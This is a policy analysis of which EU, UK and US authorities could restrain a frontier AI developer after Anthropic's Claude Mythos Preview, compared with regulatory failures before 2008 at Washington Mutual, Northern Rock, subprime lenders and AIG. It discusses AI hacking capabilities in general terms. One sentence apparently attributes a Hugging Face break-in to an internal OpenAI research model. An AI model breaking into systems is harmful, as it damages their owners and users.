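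British regulators have real power over those users. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can penalise a bank that uses AI carelessly, for example, and the data-protection regulator can order a company to stop misusing personal data. A developer can come under some of these laws too, if it handles personal data or runs a service that they cover. But a dangerous hacking ability does not by itself break data-protection law. (Britain and the EU also have separate rules for critical suppliers to finance.)

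This puts the legal responsibility on firms that may not understand the model. A developer knows many of its model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it, and the customer may not know those weaknesses. The FCA's Mills Review acknowledges that when firms delegate decisions to agents, the regulator may be unable to identify who is responsible for the outcome.

For the model itself, British authorities rely on persuasion. According to Karpf's *The Mythos Deferral*, the Bank of England and the National Cyber Security Centre were among six authorities that publicly thanked Anthropic when it held back Mythos Preview from general release in April. Karpf concedes that informal cooperation has worked before, as in international banking standards, and can move faster than legislation. But banking supervisors could agree on measurable capital ratios, and there is no comparable measure of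 whether a model is safe enough for banks. Cooperation also fails if one important developer refuses to take part.

### One dangerous model, two governments

Suppose an American company plans to release a model in both the EU and Britain in three weeks, and tests show that the model can break into widely used payment software.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it before release | The AI Office, if the company or a whistleblower tells it | AISI, if the company gave it access and the tests reveal the ability |
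| Who may act before release | The Commission, but its authority is disputed | No body with power over the developer; regulators can direct the firms they supervise |
| Who may act after release | The Commission, by requesting restriction or withdrawal and fining a refusal | The same regulators, still only over their own firms |
| How quickly | No fixed timetable; the company normally has a right to be heard first | A warning could go out the same day, but an order to the developer would need new law |

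The AI Office might already know that the model exists, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of finding that a model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk. That notice doesn't have to mention hacking. Signatories of the Code of Practice, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, also promise a report on each model's risks, but they generally have until the model's release to submit it, which is late for deciding whether to release the model.

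If the Commission did hear in time, it could open talks with the company and warn that it would act on launch day. It could also make any safety commitments the company offered legally binding. After the launch it could request a withdrawal. The company would normally get at least ten working days to respond, which is a long time to leave a working hacking tool on sale, although the Commission can shorten or skip this period in an urgent case.

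In Britain, AISI could tell the developer within hours what it had found, and could alert the National Cyber Security Centre. Financial regulators could press banks to patch their software before the launch. The developer could still launch on schedule. If it cooperated, it would probably delay the launch or add safeguards, and Britain would then have dealt with the danger sooner than the EU.

Even promptly withdrawing the model from the European market would protect Europe only partly, because a criminal elsewhere could still use it against a bank in Frankfurt. Both governments would therefore need the bank to patch its software whatever the developer did.

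AISI could in principle pass its findings to the AI Office, which would combine British visibility with European authority. But developers give AISI access voluntarily and might withdraw it if a British test could lead to a European fine. The EU has less to lose by enforcing its rules because it can compel access to models on its market. If Britain gave AISI authority over developers, it would be safest to make access compulsory in the same law.

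## Financial supervisors and the AI companies that banks depend on

Bank supervisors have strong powers over banks and almost none over AI developers. This became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, because banks use operating systems and browsers that the model could break into. Over the next eight months, financial authorities studied the danger closely and gave banks a lot of work to do, but none had clear legal power to make a developer change or delay a model.

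### The response to Mythos

Within days of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of large American banks to an urgent meeting. American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* reports that the Bank of England planned to discuss the model in two of its groups. It also reports that the US Treasury's technology staff wanted to use the model to look for software flaws, for which the department had to request access from Anthropic like anyone else.

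The evidence about the danger was mixed. AISI, the British testing body, found that Mythos could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, but the model failed completely in tests on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so nobody knew whether the model could break into a well-protected bank. In July, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), gave a similar caution in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, but added that models had already overcome limits that once looked important and that authorities could not assume the remaining ones would last.

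Anthropic decided which banks could use Mythos to find their own weaknesses. JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley were among its partners, and Goldman Sachs also had the model. In May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks of all sizes were concerned about access (quoted in Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*). At the end of that month, British banks had still not worked out how to get the model, according to Bailey. Their supervisors had no power to grant them access.

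Financial authorities supported both restricting access to new models and widening it. Bailey wrote that some restriction was an important part of managing the risk. In *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, called for measures to give the EU "adequate and proportionate access" to new models. It also warned against arrangements that favoured certain countries or types of institution. Both positions are reasonable, but every extra defender with access is another possible source of a leak, so someone has to set a limit, and in this case the developer set it.

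In May the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA issued a joint statement telling banks to prepare for the risks from frontier AI models. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes their view that the models' hacking abilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner.

Three more warnings came on 7 July. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that rapid advances in AI, and unequal access to it, had increased the risk of cyberattacks and disruption. The ESRB published its warning after raising its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The ECB wrote to the chief executives of the largest eurozone banks, which it supervises. It sent 110 letters, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

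The ECB's letter was the most specific. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Claudia Buch (2026) asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October that covered faster patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers, and set out resources, responsibilities and dates. ECB supervisors would discuss each plan with the bank and then compare all the plans. The ECB also postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up the banks' staff, accepting less routine visibility in return for faster repairs.

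Faster repairs have their own risks. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a software flaw into a working attack, but the ESRB found the new models can do it in minutes or hours. If many serious flaws are found at once, a bank must either leave some of them open or install patches with less testing, which can cause outages. Bailey thought the volume of patching could become a systemic risk even if no criminal used the models. A developer could ease this pressure by giving defenders a longer head start before a wide release, but a bank supervisor could not require one.

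The debate turned to AI developers in August, when Bailey wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 countries. He also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. His letter called on governments to support the safe and responsible release of models "as a priority" (FSB, 2026). Hindustan Times quotes his complaint that many jurisdictions "do not have the protocols in place" to manage the development and release of frontier AI. Most of the letter's recipients would need a new law or another minister's help to put such protocols in place.

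### Orders and requests

| Body | What it asked for in 2026 | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Action plans from large eurozone banks | Changes at those banks |
| Bank of England | Better defences and recovery at British financial firms | Changes at the firms it supervises and, since 13 July, in some services of four designated suppliers |
| Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators | Answers about how banks use and control AI | Changes at the banks they supervise |
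| European Supervisory Authorities | Better prevention, detection and recovery at EU financial firms | Mainly information from designated suppliers, and inspections of them |
| European Systemic Risk Board | Attention to the risk in other authorities' work | Nothing |
| Financial Stability Board | Safe release of models, and stronger recovery plans at financial firms | Nothing |

The FSB, which came closest to addressing the source of the danger, had no power to order anything. The ESRB could have gone a little further by issuing a formal recommendation, which recipients must either follow or explain why they have not. It chose to issue a warning, which carries no such duty.

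Even the bodies with authority over banks mostly made requests rather than giving orders. The ECB's letter is worded as a request, though the ECB can make binding demands of a bank that ignores the letter. The European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, published *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), whose annex lists many possible precautions but explicitly adds no requirements.

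In the United States, the three main bank regulators asked banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that in October these regulators were still gathering information and had not yet told banks what to do. British authorities also preferred working with the industry to writing new requirements. These regulators had the legal power to order changes at the banks but chose not to use it. That may have been sensible, since a detailed rule about AI agents could be out of date within months.

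Nobody was clearly in charge of the whole problem. The chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked Bailey which part of the British system led on financial services. Bailey replied that cyber resilience was "inherently a shared responsibility" between regulators, government and national security authorities. He said the Treasury was the lead department for the sector's resilience, and described close work with the FCA, the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI. These bodies appear to cooperate, but none of them could order a developer to hold back a model.

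Supervisors still have a good reason to concentrate on banks. Bailey told MPs that a more powerful model replaces each new one after only two or three months, and that developers expect open versions that anyone can run. Criminals will therefore get these abilities eventually, whatever any regulator does, and a bank with strong defences will be safer whichever model they use. But strong defences take time to build. In the same hearing, recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Nathanaël Benjamin of the Bank of England said that defenders typically get access before attackers, which gives them time to find and fix weaknesses. The length of that head start depends largely on when and how developers release their models.

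### How much financial authorities can see

Many financial authorities also know little about how the firms they supervise use AI. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 central banks and financial authorities, 350 financial firms and more than 140 AI vendors across 151 countries. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that only 24% of the authorities collected data on how the industry was adopting AI, and another 43% had no plans to start within two years. Financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors.

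The survey ended before Anthropic announced Mythos, and some authorities have probably changed their plans since. An authority that collects no statistics on AI may also learn a lot from ordinary inspections. Even good data on adoption would show only which firms use AI and for what, not what an unreleased model can do. An authority could therefore close the gap that the survey found and still be surprised by the next model like Mythos.

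The survey also found widespread dependence on a few developers. OpenAI was used by 69% of all respondents and 76% of those in the industry. Just over half used Google's models, and a little more than a third used Anthropic's. Using OpenAI could mean anything from letting staff use a chatbot to running fraud checks, so these figures don't measure how heavily respondents depend on each developer.

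### Bringing suppliers inside the perimeter

Financial regulators already had a version of this problem with cloud computing, because one cloud company's outage can disrupt many banks at once. Legislators responded by letting regulators oversee some suppliers directly. Regulators can also influence a supplier through its customers, by requiring banks to put certain terms in their contracts or to stop using the supplier.

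#### The United Kingdom

A 2023 law lets the British Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury first consults the supplier and the financial regulators. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups.

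The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA oversee these suppliers jointly. They can gather information, and make and enforce rules for critical third parties. According to Thomas's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, they can also require scenario tests, incident reports, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts. The statute also lets them give a supplier directions and, if it breaks the rules, restrict or prohibit its services to financial firms. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers, so the regulators can also press a bank to change how it uses a supplier.

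One MP asked how far officials could see inside the suppliers' "black boxes", and whether they had the staff and knowledge to hold such companies to account. Benjamin answered that the four companies were very open to discussion and that the PRA had entire divisions of specialists in operational resilience. That expertise is mostly about keeping services running. Judging what a frontier model can do takes different skills, which in the British government are concentrated in AISI.

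#### The European Union

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has a similar regime. Financial firms must keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, and the European Supervisory Authorities use these registers to identify the suppliers that matter most. They consider a supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish List Of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that other suppliers can apply for designation and that the initial oversight staff numbered about 30.

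One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. It can demand documents, investigate, and inspect premises. If the supplier refuses, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum penalty is about €274,000 a day, or roughly €50 million over six months.

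The overseer has much less power to change what the supplier does, because it can only make recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow them and, if not, why. The overseer can publicise a refusal or a poor explanation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. DORA gives the overseer good visibility of the supplier but leaves most of the binding authority with the banks' own supervisors.

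DORA also affects suppliers that have not been designated as critical. It requires banks' contracts with them to cover matters such as incident notification, audits, inspections and the right to terminate, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains. An AI developer that sells directly to European banks may therefore already have duties under these contracts. But banks must negotiate and enforce the contracts themselves, and a small bank has little leverage over a company the size of OpenAI.

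Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses are critical suppliers under both regimes. In January 2026 British and European regulators signed a memorandum on overseeing such suppliers, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

#### The United States

American law does not require a designation. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hires an outside company for certain services, the bank's federal regulator can regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of making the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first. Regulators can issue orders to carry out the act, and under general banking law they can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, which could include relying on a badly controlled supplier. (The federal council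 that monitors financial stability can designate some companies for closer supervision, but they must be financial ones.)

The act was written when banks kept paper records, and it covers clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions. An AI model that processes a bank's loan files would probably qualify, while one that writes its advertisements might not. The regulator's power covers only the work done for the bank, not the rest of the developer's business.

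The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which regulates credit unions (lenders owned by their members), lacks even this power. It could examine vendors for a few years around 2000, when governments feared that computers would fail on 1 January of that year, but Congress let the power expire at the end of 2001. The NCUA can still examine credit unions and ask their vendors to cooperate, but a vendor can refuse.

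The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested in 2015 that Congress consider giving the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) authority to examine technology vendors. GAO repeated the suggestion in a May 2025 report on AI in financial services, because credit unions increasingly depend on outside companies for AI and Congress had still not acted. If a vendor sells the same AI lending tool to a bank and a credit union, federal bank examiners may be able to inspect its work for the bank, but the NCUA cannot require the vendor to show its work for the credit union.

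Credit union trade groups have opposed the change, arguing that it would duplicate other regulators' examinations and that credit unions would pay for it. The duplication argument is fair for vendors that also serve banks, since the NCUA could rely on the bank regulators' reports if they shared them. It does not apply to vendors that serve only credit unions, because the bank regulators have no reason to examine them.

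### Has anyone designated a frontier AI developer?

Neither the EU's list at the start of December 2026 nor Britain's first four designations included a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. This will probably change in the EU. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, expects AI companies to qualify eventually and said they were interested in taking part. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* also quotes Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank, who expected an AI company on the list "sooner rather than later", though neither official gave a date.

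In Britain, the Treasury Committee also called in January for the government to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury has left room for more designations, but a minister told the committee in July that she expected only a small number, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). She also stressed that designation implies no judgment about the quality or security of a company's services.

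Google is a harder case because it develops frontier models and has a cloud business on both lists. But the British designation names one subsidiary, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, and HM Treasury states that oversight applies only to systemic services for the financial sector. Regulators can use the designation to ask how that subsidiary would keep a bank's systems running during an outage, but not whether Google should train its next Gemini model.

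### What these regimes cannot reach

Supplier regimes deal with the danger that a service banks depend on will fail. Mythos, however, alarmed supervisors mainly because somebody might use such a model to attack a bank. The two dangers can come from the same company, but addressing them requires different powers.

A developer with no customers in finance could publish a model that anyone can download and that is very good at breaking into payment software. Since no bank depends on the developer, it would not meet the criteria for designation in Britain or the EU. There would also be no contract for a bank to renegotiate or service for a regulator to suspend. If half of Europe's banks used a developer's models, and the European Supervisory Authorities had designated it, the authorities could inspect its arrangements for backups and recovery and recommend better ones, but the developer could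 still release a much more dangerous model the following week.

Training is even further out of financial supervisors' reach, because it happens before there is any service to sell. The research model largely responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was for OpenAI's internal use, so no bank was a customer for it.

Restricting banks' use of a model can also backfire. A restriction makes sense if the model gives bad answers about loans, since the harm stops when the bank stops using it. But if the worry is hacking, a ban leaves criminals as capable as before and deprives the bank of a tool for finding its own weaknesses. In October, supervisors in Britain and the United States were instead encouraging banks to use frontier AI to look for flaws.

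A bold regulator might use the threat of a ban as leverage. Banks are valuable customers, so a developer might delay a release to keep them. But these laws exist to keep financial services running, and a company could reasonably argue in court that the regulator was using them to control something else. Critics of Washington's export controls in June made much the same complaint.

Designating developers would still be useful. Banks need to know when a model they rely on is about to change, and designation would give regulators a formal right to information that they now get mostly through goodwill. Regulators might learn about a dangerous ability before the public does. In the EU, they could then alert the AI Office, which has power over models on the market. A British regulator with the same information could warn the banks and AISI, but it could not alert anyone with the power to stop the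 release.

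## Financial crises in which one regulator saw and another decided

Financial supervisors have often worried about a danger that someone else had the power to reduce. Before the 2008 crash, US and British regulators noticed several of the problems that later caused the damage. Official inquiries afterwards obtained the regulators' ratings, letters and emails, so these cases are unusually well documented. They also differ from one another more than the usual story of ignored warnings suggests.

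### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual was a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets that had grown by making risky home loans with lax checks on borrowers. Two federal agencies watched it. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), its primary supervisor, examined the bank and could give it orders. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured its depositors and would have to pay them if the bank failed.

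Each agency had its own scale. The OTS rated the bank's overall condition from 1 (best) to 5, using a system called CAMELS that all federal bank supervisors share. The FDIC graded the danger to its insurance fund from A (low) to E (serious). The two sets of ratings come from the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010):

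| Date | FDIC grade | OTS rating |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | B | 2 |
| July 2004 | B/C | 2 |
| June 2007 | C | 2 |
| March 2008 | D | 3 |
| June 2008 | E | 3 |

The FDIC's falling grades for Washington Mutual had almost no effect, even on what the FDIC charged the bank for insurance. FDIC regulations tied premiums mainly to the OTS rating and the bank's capital. In June 2008 Washington Mutual had the worst FDIC grade but was still in the second-best of four premium classes.

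#### How the OTS restricted the FDIC

The FDIC had one full-time examiner assigned to the bank. Under a 2002 agreement between the banking agencies, it could bring in more only by asking the OTS in writing and showing that the bank was undercapitalised, had a rating of 3 or worse, or was in materially deteriorating condition. The OTS then decided whether the FDIC had made its case. The inspectors general called this logic circular, because the FDIC needed access to find out how risky the bank was but had to show that it was risky to get access. In internal emails, OTS officials read the agreement more strictly, as requiring a rating of 3. Since the OTS set the rating, it could then keep the FDIC out by not downgrading the bank.

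The FDIC asked every year from 2005:

- In 2005 the OTS agreed, but did not let the FDIC look at the group's subprime lender, because that company belonged to the bank's parent and not to the bank.
- In 2006 it refused. After the dispute reached both agencies' headquarters, it let the FDIC's resident examiner work on site while OTS staff were there, with all requests for information going through the OTS.
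- In 2007 it agreed but withheld the files on home loans. The FDIC wanted them because it doubted that OTS examiners had reviewed them properly.
- In 2008 it agreed again, but complained that nine examiners was a lot.

The loan files matter most because poor checks on borrowers were a major cause of the bank's failure, and an outsider could have seen in the files how poor those checks were.

#### What the OTS did with its own power

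The OTS found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. It had full authority to order corrections, but it used only informal measures and relied largely on the bank's own system to track whether the bank had fixed the deficiencies.

In March 2008 the OTS asked the bank's directors to pass a resolution committing them to improvements. The bank's own staff drafted the resolution. Two OTS managers objected that the draft required no specific corrections, but their regional director approved it anyway. The OTS began preparing a stronger agreement in June and signed it on 7 September, after dropping a review of the directors' oversight at the bank's request. It closed the bank on 25 September, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

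This was mostly inaction by the OTS, which could lawfully have issued an order years earlier. The Senate subcommittee's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) describes the same pattern, in which the bank promised corrections, did not make them, and faced no enforcement until it was losing billions. The OTS also had a financial reason to be lenient, since Washington Mutual's examination fees made up a significant part of its budget. Financial Planning's *WaMu policing slammed, Levin blames OTS execs* quotes a 2007 email in which the OTS director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent, asset-wise".

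#### The backup power that the FDIC did not use

The FDIC could legally have taken enforcement action itself, but it first had to send the OTS a formal recommendation and wait up to 60 days. It then needed the approval of its own board, which included the director of the OTS. A faster route for emergencies also required the board's approval.

FDIC officials briefly considered this in 2008 but decided it would be easier to persuade the OTS to lower its rating. On 11 August they argued for a 4 in a memorandum to the OTS. The OTS replied in September that the regional offices had not finished their discussions, and it agreed to the 4 only a week before the bank closed. If the FDIC had sent a formal recommendation on 11 August, the 60 days would have ended on 10 October, 15 days after the failure. If it had sent one on 8 May, the date of the first email that recorded the disagreement, it could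 have gone to its board on 7 July.

But the FDIC was less alarmed than its grades suggest. It agreed with the OTS's rating of 2 until 2008, because borrowers were still repaying and the risks had not yet appeared as losses. Its extra examinations did not change its mind until the middle of 2008. Reviewing the loan files might have changed its mind sooner, although FDIC examiners told the inspectors general that nobody could have predicted how far house prices would fall.

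The two agencies had different aims by then. A former FDIC chairman explained that a supervisor tries to help a bank recover, while an insurer wants to step in early, when the bank is still worth something to a buyer. In July the FDIC thought the bank needed another $5 billion in capital. The OTS considered the FDIC's model faulty and the bank's capital sufficient. The bank still met the legal definition of "well-capitalised" on the day it closed.

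The FDIC estimated that liquidating Washington Mutual would cost about $41.5 billion, more than its whole insurance fund. JPMorgan Chase bought the bank the day it failed, and the fund lost nothing, though shareholders did. The inspectors general acknowledged that nobody can know whether earlier enforcement would have saved the bank. They found many of the same problems between the FDIC and the OTS at IndyMac, a smaller lender whose failure in July 2008 used up 24% of the fund.

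#### The revised agreement of 2010

According to the FDIC (2010), its board voted on 12 July 2010 to revise the agreement. Thompson, Murton and Glassman (2010), in *Approval of the Interagency Memorandum of Understanding on Special Examinations*, set out the reasons and the draft text. It made three main changes:

- The FDIC could keep up to five full-time staff at the largest banks and three at other large, complex ones.
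- If a primary supervisor refused to let the FDIC join an examination, the FDIC could give notice and carry out its own.
- The other agencies explicitly recognised that the agreement did not limit the FDIC's statutory power to examine any insured bank.

Even before that last change, the statute let the FDIC's board order an examination whenever it thought one necessary for insurance purposes, so the FDIC had accepted a restriction in 2002 that Congress had not imposed. In 2005 the board had also given its chairman authority to settle disputes under the agreement. Much of what blocked the FDIC was therefore the agencies' habit of deferring to one another.

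Dugan (2010), who headed another bank regulator, supported the new agreement but warned against undermining the primary supervisor's responsibility and accountability. His concern was reasonable, since a second regulator can make the first less careful. The agreement improved only the FDIC's visibility and left the 60-day wait for enforcement action in place.

### The Bank of England before 2012

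In 1998 the British government moved bank supervision from the Bank of England to a new regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA supervised individual firms, the Treasury was responsible for the legal framework, and the Bank watched over the stability of the financial system. A memorandum described these roles, but the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee later criticised it for defining them inadequately, according to UK Parliament's *Lords publish banking supervision and regulation report* (2009).

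The Bank saw trouble coming, at least in general terms. The Independent's *MPs accuse regulators of being 'deficient'* reports that the Bank and the FSA repeatedly told banks in the first half of 2007 that they were lending too freely, and that the banks took little notice. In July 2007 the Bank identified liquidity (banks' ability to find cash when they need it) as a "central concern" but took no further action, according to Bdaily's *Bank of England under fire for poor governance during financial crisis* (2015), which cites minutes of the Bank's governing body.

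Two months later the mortgage lender Northern Rock, which relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets, could no longer borrow from them. On the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that it had asked the Bank for emergency support. By the next day savers were queuing outside its branches, in the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The run ended after the government promised to guarantee the deposits.

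#### Who was to blame for Northern Rock?

The *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, put most of the blame on the lender's directors and their "reckless business model". It also found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty. The committee criticised the three authorities for having no clear leader, but it advised against dismantling the arrangement.

The FSA supervised Northern Rock and had authority over it, so the bank is a poor example of a regulator seeing a risk but being unable to act. But Britain lacked a legal procedure for taking over a failing bank while protecting its depositors, and officials knew this. In UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the chairman of the Public Accounts Committee says the Treasury's lack of preparedness was evident as early as 2004, and that "nothing much was done". Parliament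 created the procedure in the Banking Act 2009, and the Bank of England used it that March when a building society failed.

#### Responsibility without power

The same act gave the Bank a statutory duty to protect financial stability. In June 2009 its governor, Mervyn King, told bankers at the Mansion House in London that he did not know how to fulfil it. Apart from using the new procedure for failed banks, the Bank could only issue warnings. King (2009) compared it to a church that people attend for weddings and burials while ignoring the sermons. He thought warnings were unlikely to change behaviour that was making people a lot of money.

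King repeated the complaint to MPs a few days later. In the Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009), he says he would be perfectly content for the Bank only to publish reports and make speeches, as long as Parliament understood that this was all it could do. He objected to being held responsible later for not acting.

King had a good point, but the Bank had more power than he suggested. It set interest rates, which affect borrowing throughout the economy. King argued against raising them to restrain the banks, because that would have increased unemployment. He also conceded that before 2007 the Bank had been wrong to avoid "treading on the toes" of the FSA, especially over smaller firms. The Bank's poor visibility was therefore partly self-imposed, much like the FDIC's.

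It was also unclear what powers the Bank should have had to prevent crises, so the authority to give orders would not have helped it much. In the Mansion House speech, King said experts were a long way from identifying the precise rules that would help. He, the FSA and the Treasury all thought it premature to decide who should hold such powers before working out what they were.

The UK government that took office in 2010 was much more critical of the old system. Its paper *A new approach to financial regulation* (2010) described an "underlap" of the kind Gersen writes about, meaning that no institution had the responsibility, authority and powers to monitor the whole system and respond to what it found. It argues that the 2009 act made things worse by adding responsibility without power. The previous government had part-nationalised two of the world's largest banks and spent hundreds of billions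 of pounds on other interventions, so its successor understandably wanted a bigger change. But ministers also had a political interest in blaming a system that their opponents had built. A year earlier, the Treasury had argued that the authorities' judgements mattered more than the structure, and that no country's structure had fully protected it.

In 2012 Parliament passed a law that gave a committee inside the Bank powers over risks to the whole system.

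### Subprime lending in the United States

American states saw the abuses in subprime lending (loans to people with poor credit records) before most federal officials did. Borrowers complained to state attorneys general and banking departments about hidden fees and loans they could never repay. North Carolina passed a law against predatory lending in 1999, and Georgia passed a stricter one in 2002.

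Federal agencies then limited the reach of such laws through pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, declared that Georgia's law did not bind those banks. It adopted a general rule to the same effect in January 2004 and treated the banks' mortgage subsidiaries the same way. The OTS had already taken a similar position for federal savings banks. In 2007 the Supreme Court upheld the OCC's approach to subsidiaries, ruling that Michigan could not license or inspect a national bank's mortgage company.

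A state official could therefore receive a complaint about a national bank's loan, conclude that the loan broke state law, and have no power to do more than write to the OCC. The OCC had authority over the bank but did not share the states' view of how serious the problem was. It also argued that it needed to protect banks from dozens of conflicting state rules.

The Federal Reserve had broader power than either. A 1994 law, the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act, required it to prohibit unfair or deceptive mortgage practices by any lender, bank or not. The Fed tightened its rules in 2001, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, found in 2011 that the tightened rules ended up covering only about 1% of subprime loans. The Fed did not adopt broad rules until July 2008, and most of those took effect in October 2009, when subprime lending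 had almost disappeared.

The Fed cannot blame this on poor visibility, because one of its governors, Edward Gramlich, had urged its chairman, Alan Greenspan, around 2000 to send examiners into the consumer lenders that bank groups owned. Greenspan opposed the idea. He generally doubted that such examinations would catch much and preferred to rely on markets. The Fed could lawfully have issued a useful order, so its failure to do so for most of a decade counts as inaction.

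#### How much did pre-emption matter?

Pre-emption probably mattered less than the states' defenders claim. Many of the most aggressive subprime lenders were independent companies that the states could regulate, and the OCC pointed out that national banks made only a minority of subprime loans. States did pursue some of the independent lenders, and obtained settlements of up to $484 million from Household International in 2002 and $325 million from Ameriquest in 2006. But subprime lending grew enormously between the two settlements, so state authority was evidently not enough even where pre-emption did not apply.

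On the other hand, a rule can matter beyond the firms it exempts. A state legislature may hesitate to pass a strict law if the local lenders it covers will lose business to national banks that it doesn't. By 2011 about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure, according to the commission, but a case history cannot show how many of them stronger state powers would have helped. (Economists have tried to measure this by comparing lenders and states.)

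In 2009 the Supreme Court restored part of the states' authority over national banks, ruling that states could sue the banks to enforce state laws that federal law had not displaced. The states still could not inspect the banks' books at will.

### AIG

Formal authority was much less of a problem at AIG, one of the world's largest insurance groups. Because AIG also owned a small savings bank, American law made the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) the supervisor of the whole group, including AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary that traded derivatives mainly from Connecticut and London.

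The subsidiary had sold credit default swaps, contracts in which it promised, for a regular fee, to cover the buyer's losses if a bundle of debt defaulted. Nearly $80 billion of these contracts covered bundles that included many subprime mortgages. AIG's models suggested that these bundles would almost never default. But many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as security if the market value of the bundle fell, or if AIG's own credit rating did. AIG could therefore run out of cash long before it had to pay for any defaults.

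In the summer of 2007, Goldman Sachs and other buyers of AIG's credit default swaps started to demand collateral. By September 2008 AIG could no longer meet the demands, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion. The total federal commitment reached about $182 billion. The government later got back more than it had put in, but taxpayers carried a very large risk for four years.

The OTS could have examined the swaps at any time and told AIG to stop selling them. Its acting director told Congress in 2009 that the agency had failed to recognise in time how dangerous the swaps were. John Reich, its director in 2008, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September of that year he had "no clue" how large AIG's liability was. The agency's staff specialised in savings banks, and some saw their job at AIG as protecting its small savings bank from the rest of the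 group.

Other explanations are also plausible. In 2000 Congress exempted most such derivatives from regulation, so no specialist agency was collecting data that might have alerted the OTS. AIG's managers misjudged the risk too, and in February 2008 its auditor found a serious weakness in how the company valued the swaps. A better supervisor might also have misjudged the risk, at least until the demands for cash began.

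New legal powers would not have helped the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversee AIG. The OTS had authority over AIG because of a minor part of the company's business, and its expertise was in that part. Financial regulators could end up in a similar position with an AI developer that they oversee only because banks use its services.

### Which step failed

| Case | Where the process broke down | Would more legal power have helped? |
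|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual | The OTS did not act on what it found, and it restricted what the FDIC could examine | Not at the OTS; a faster backup power might have helped the FDIC |
| Bank of England | Nobody had authority over risks to the whole system | Probably, once somebody had worked out which powers to use |
| Subprime lending | States lacked authority over national banks, and the Fed did not use its own | For the states, somewhat; for the Fed, no |
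| AIG | The OTS did not understand the risk | No |

In these failures, the body with authority usually heard the warning and disagreed with it. The FDIC and the OTS argued about Washington Mutual for months, and state attorneys general publicly objected to the OCC's rule. A duty to share information would therefore have changed little. Requiring the body with authority to answer warnings with reasons, or letting a second body overrule it, might have done more.

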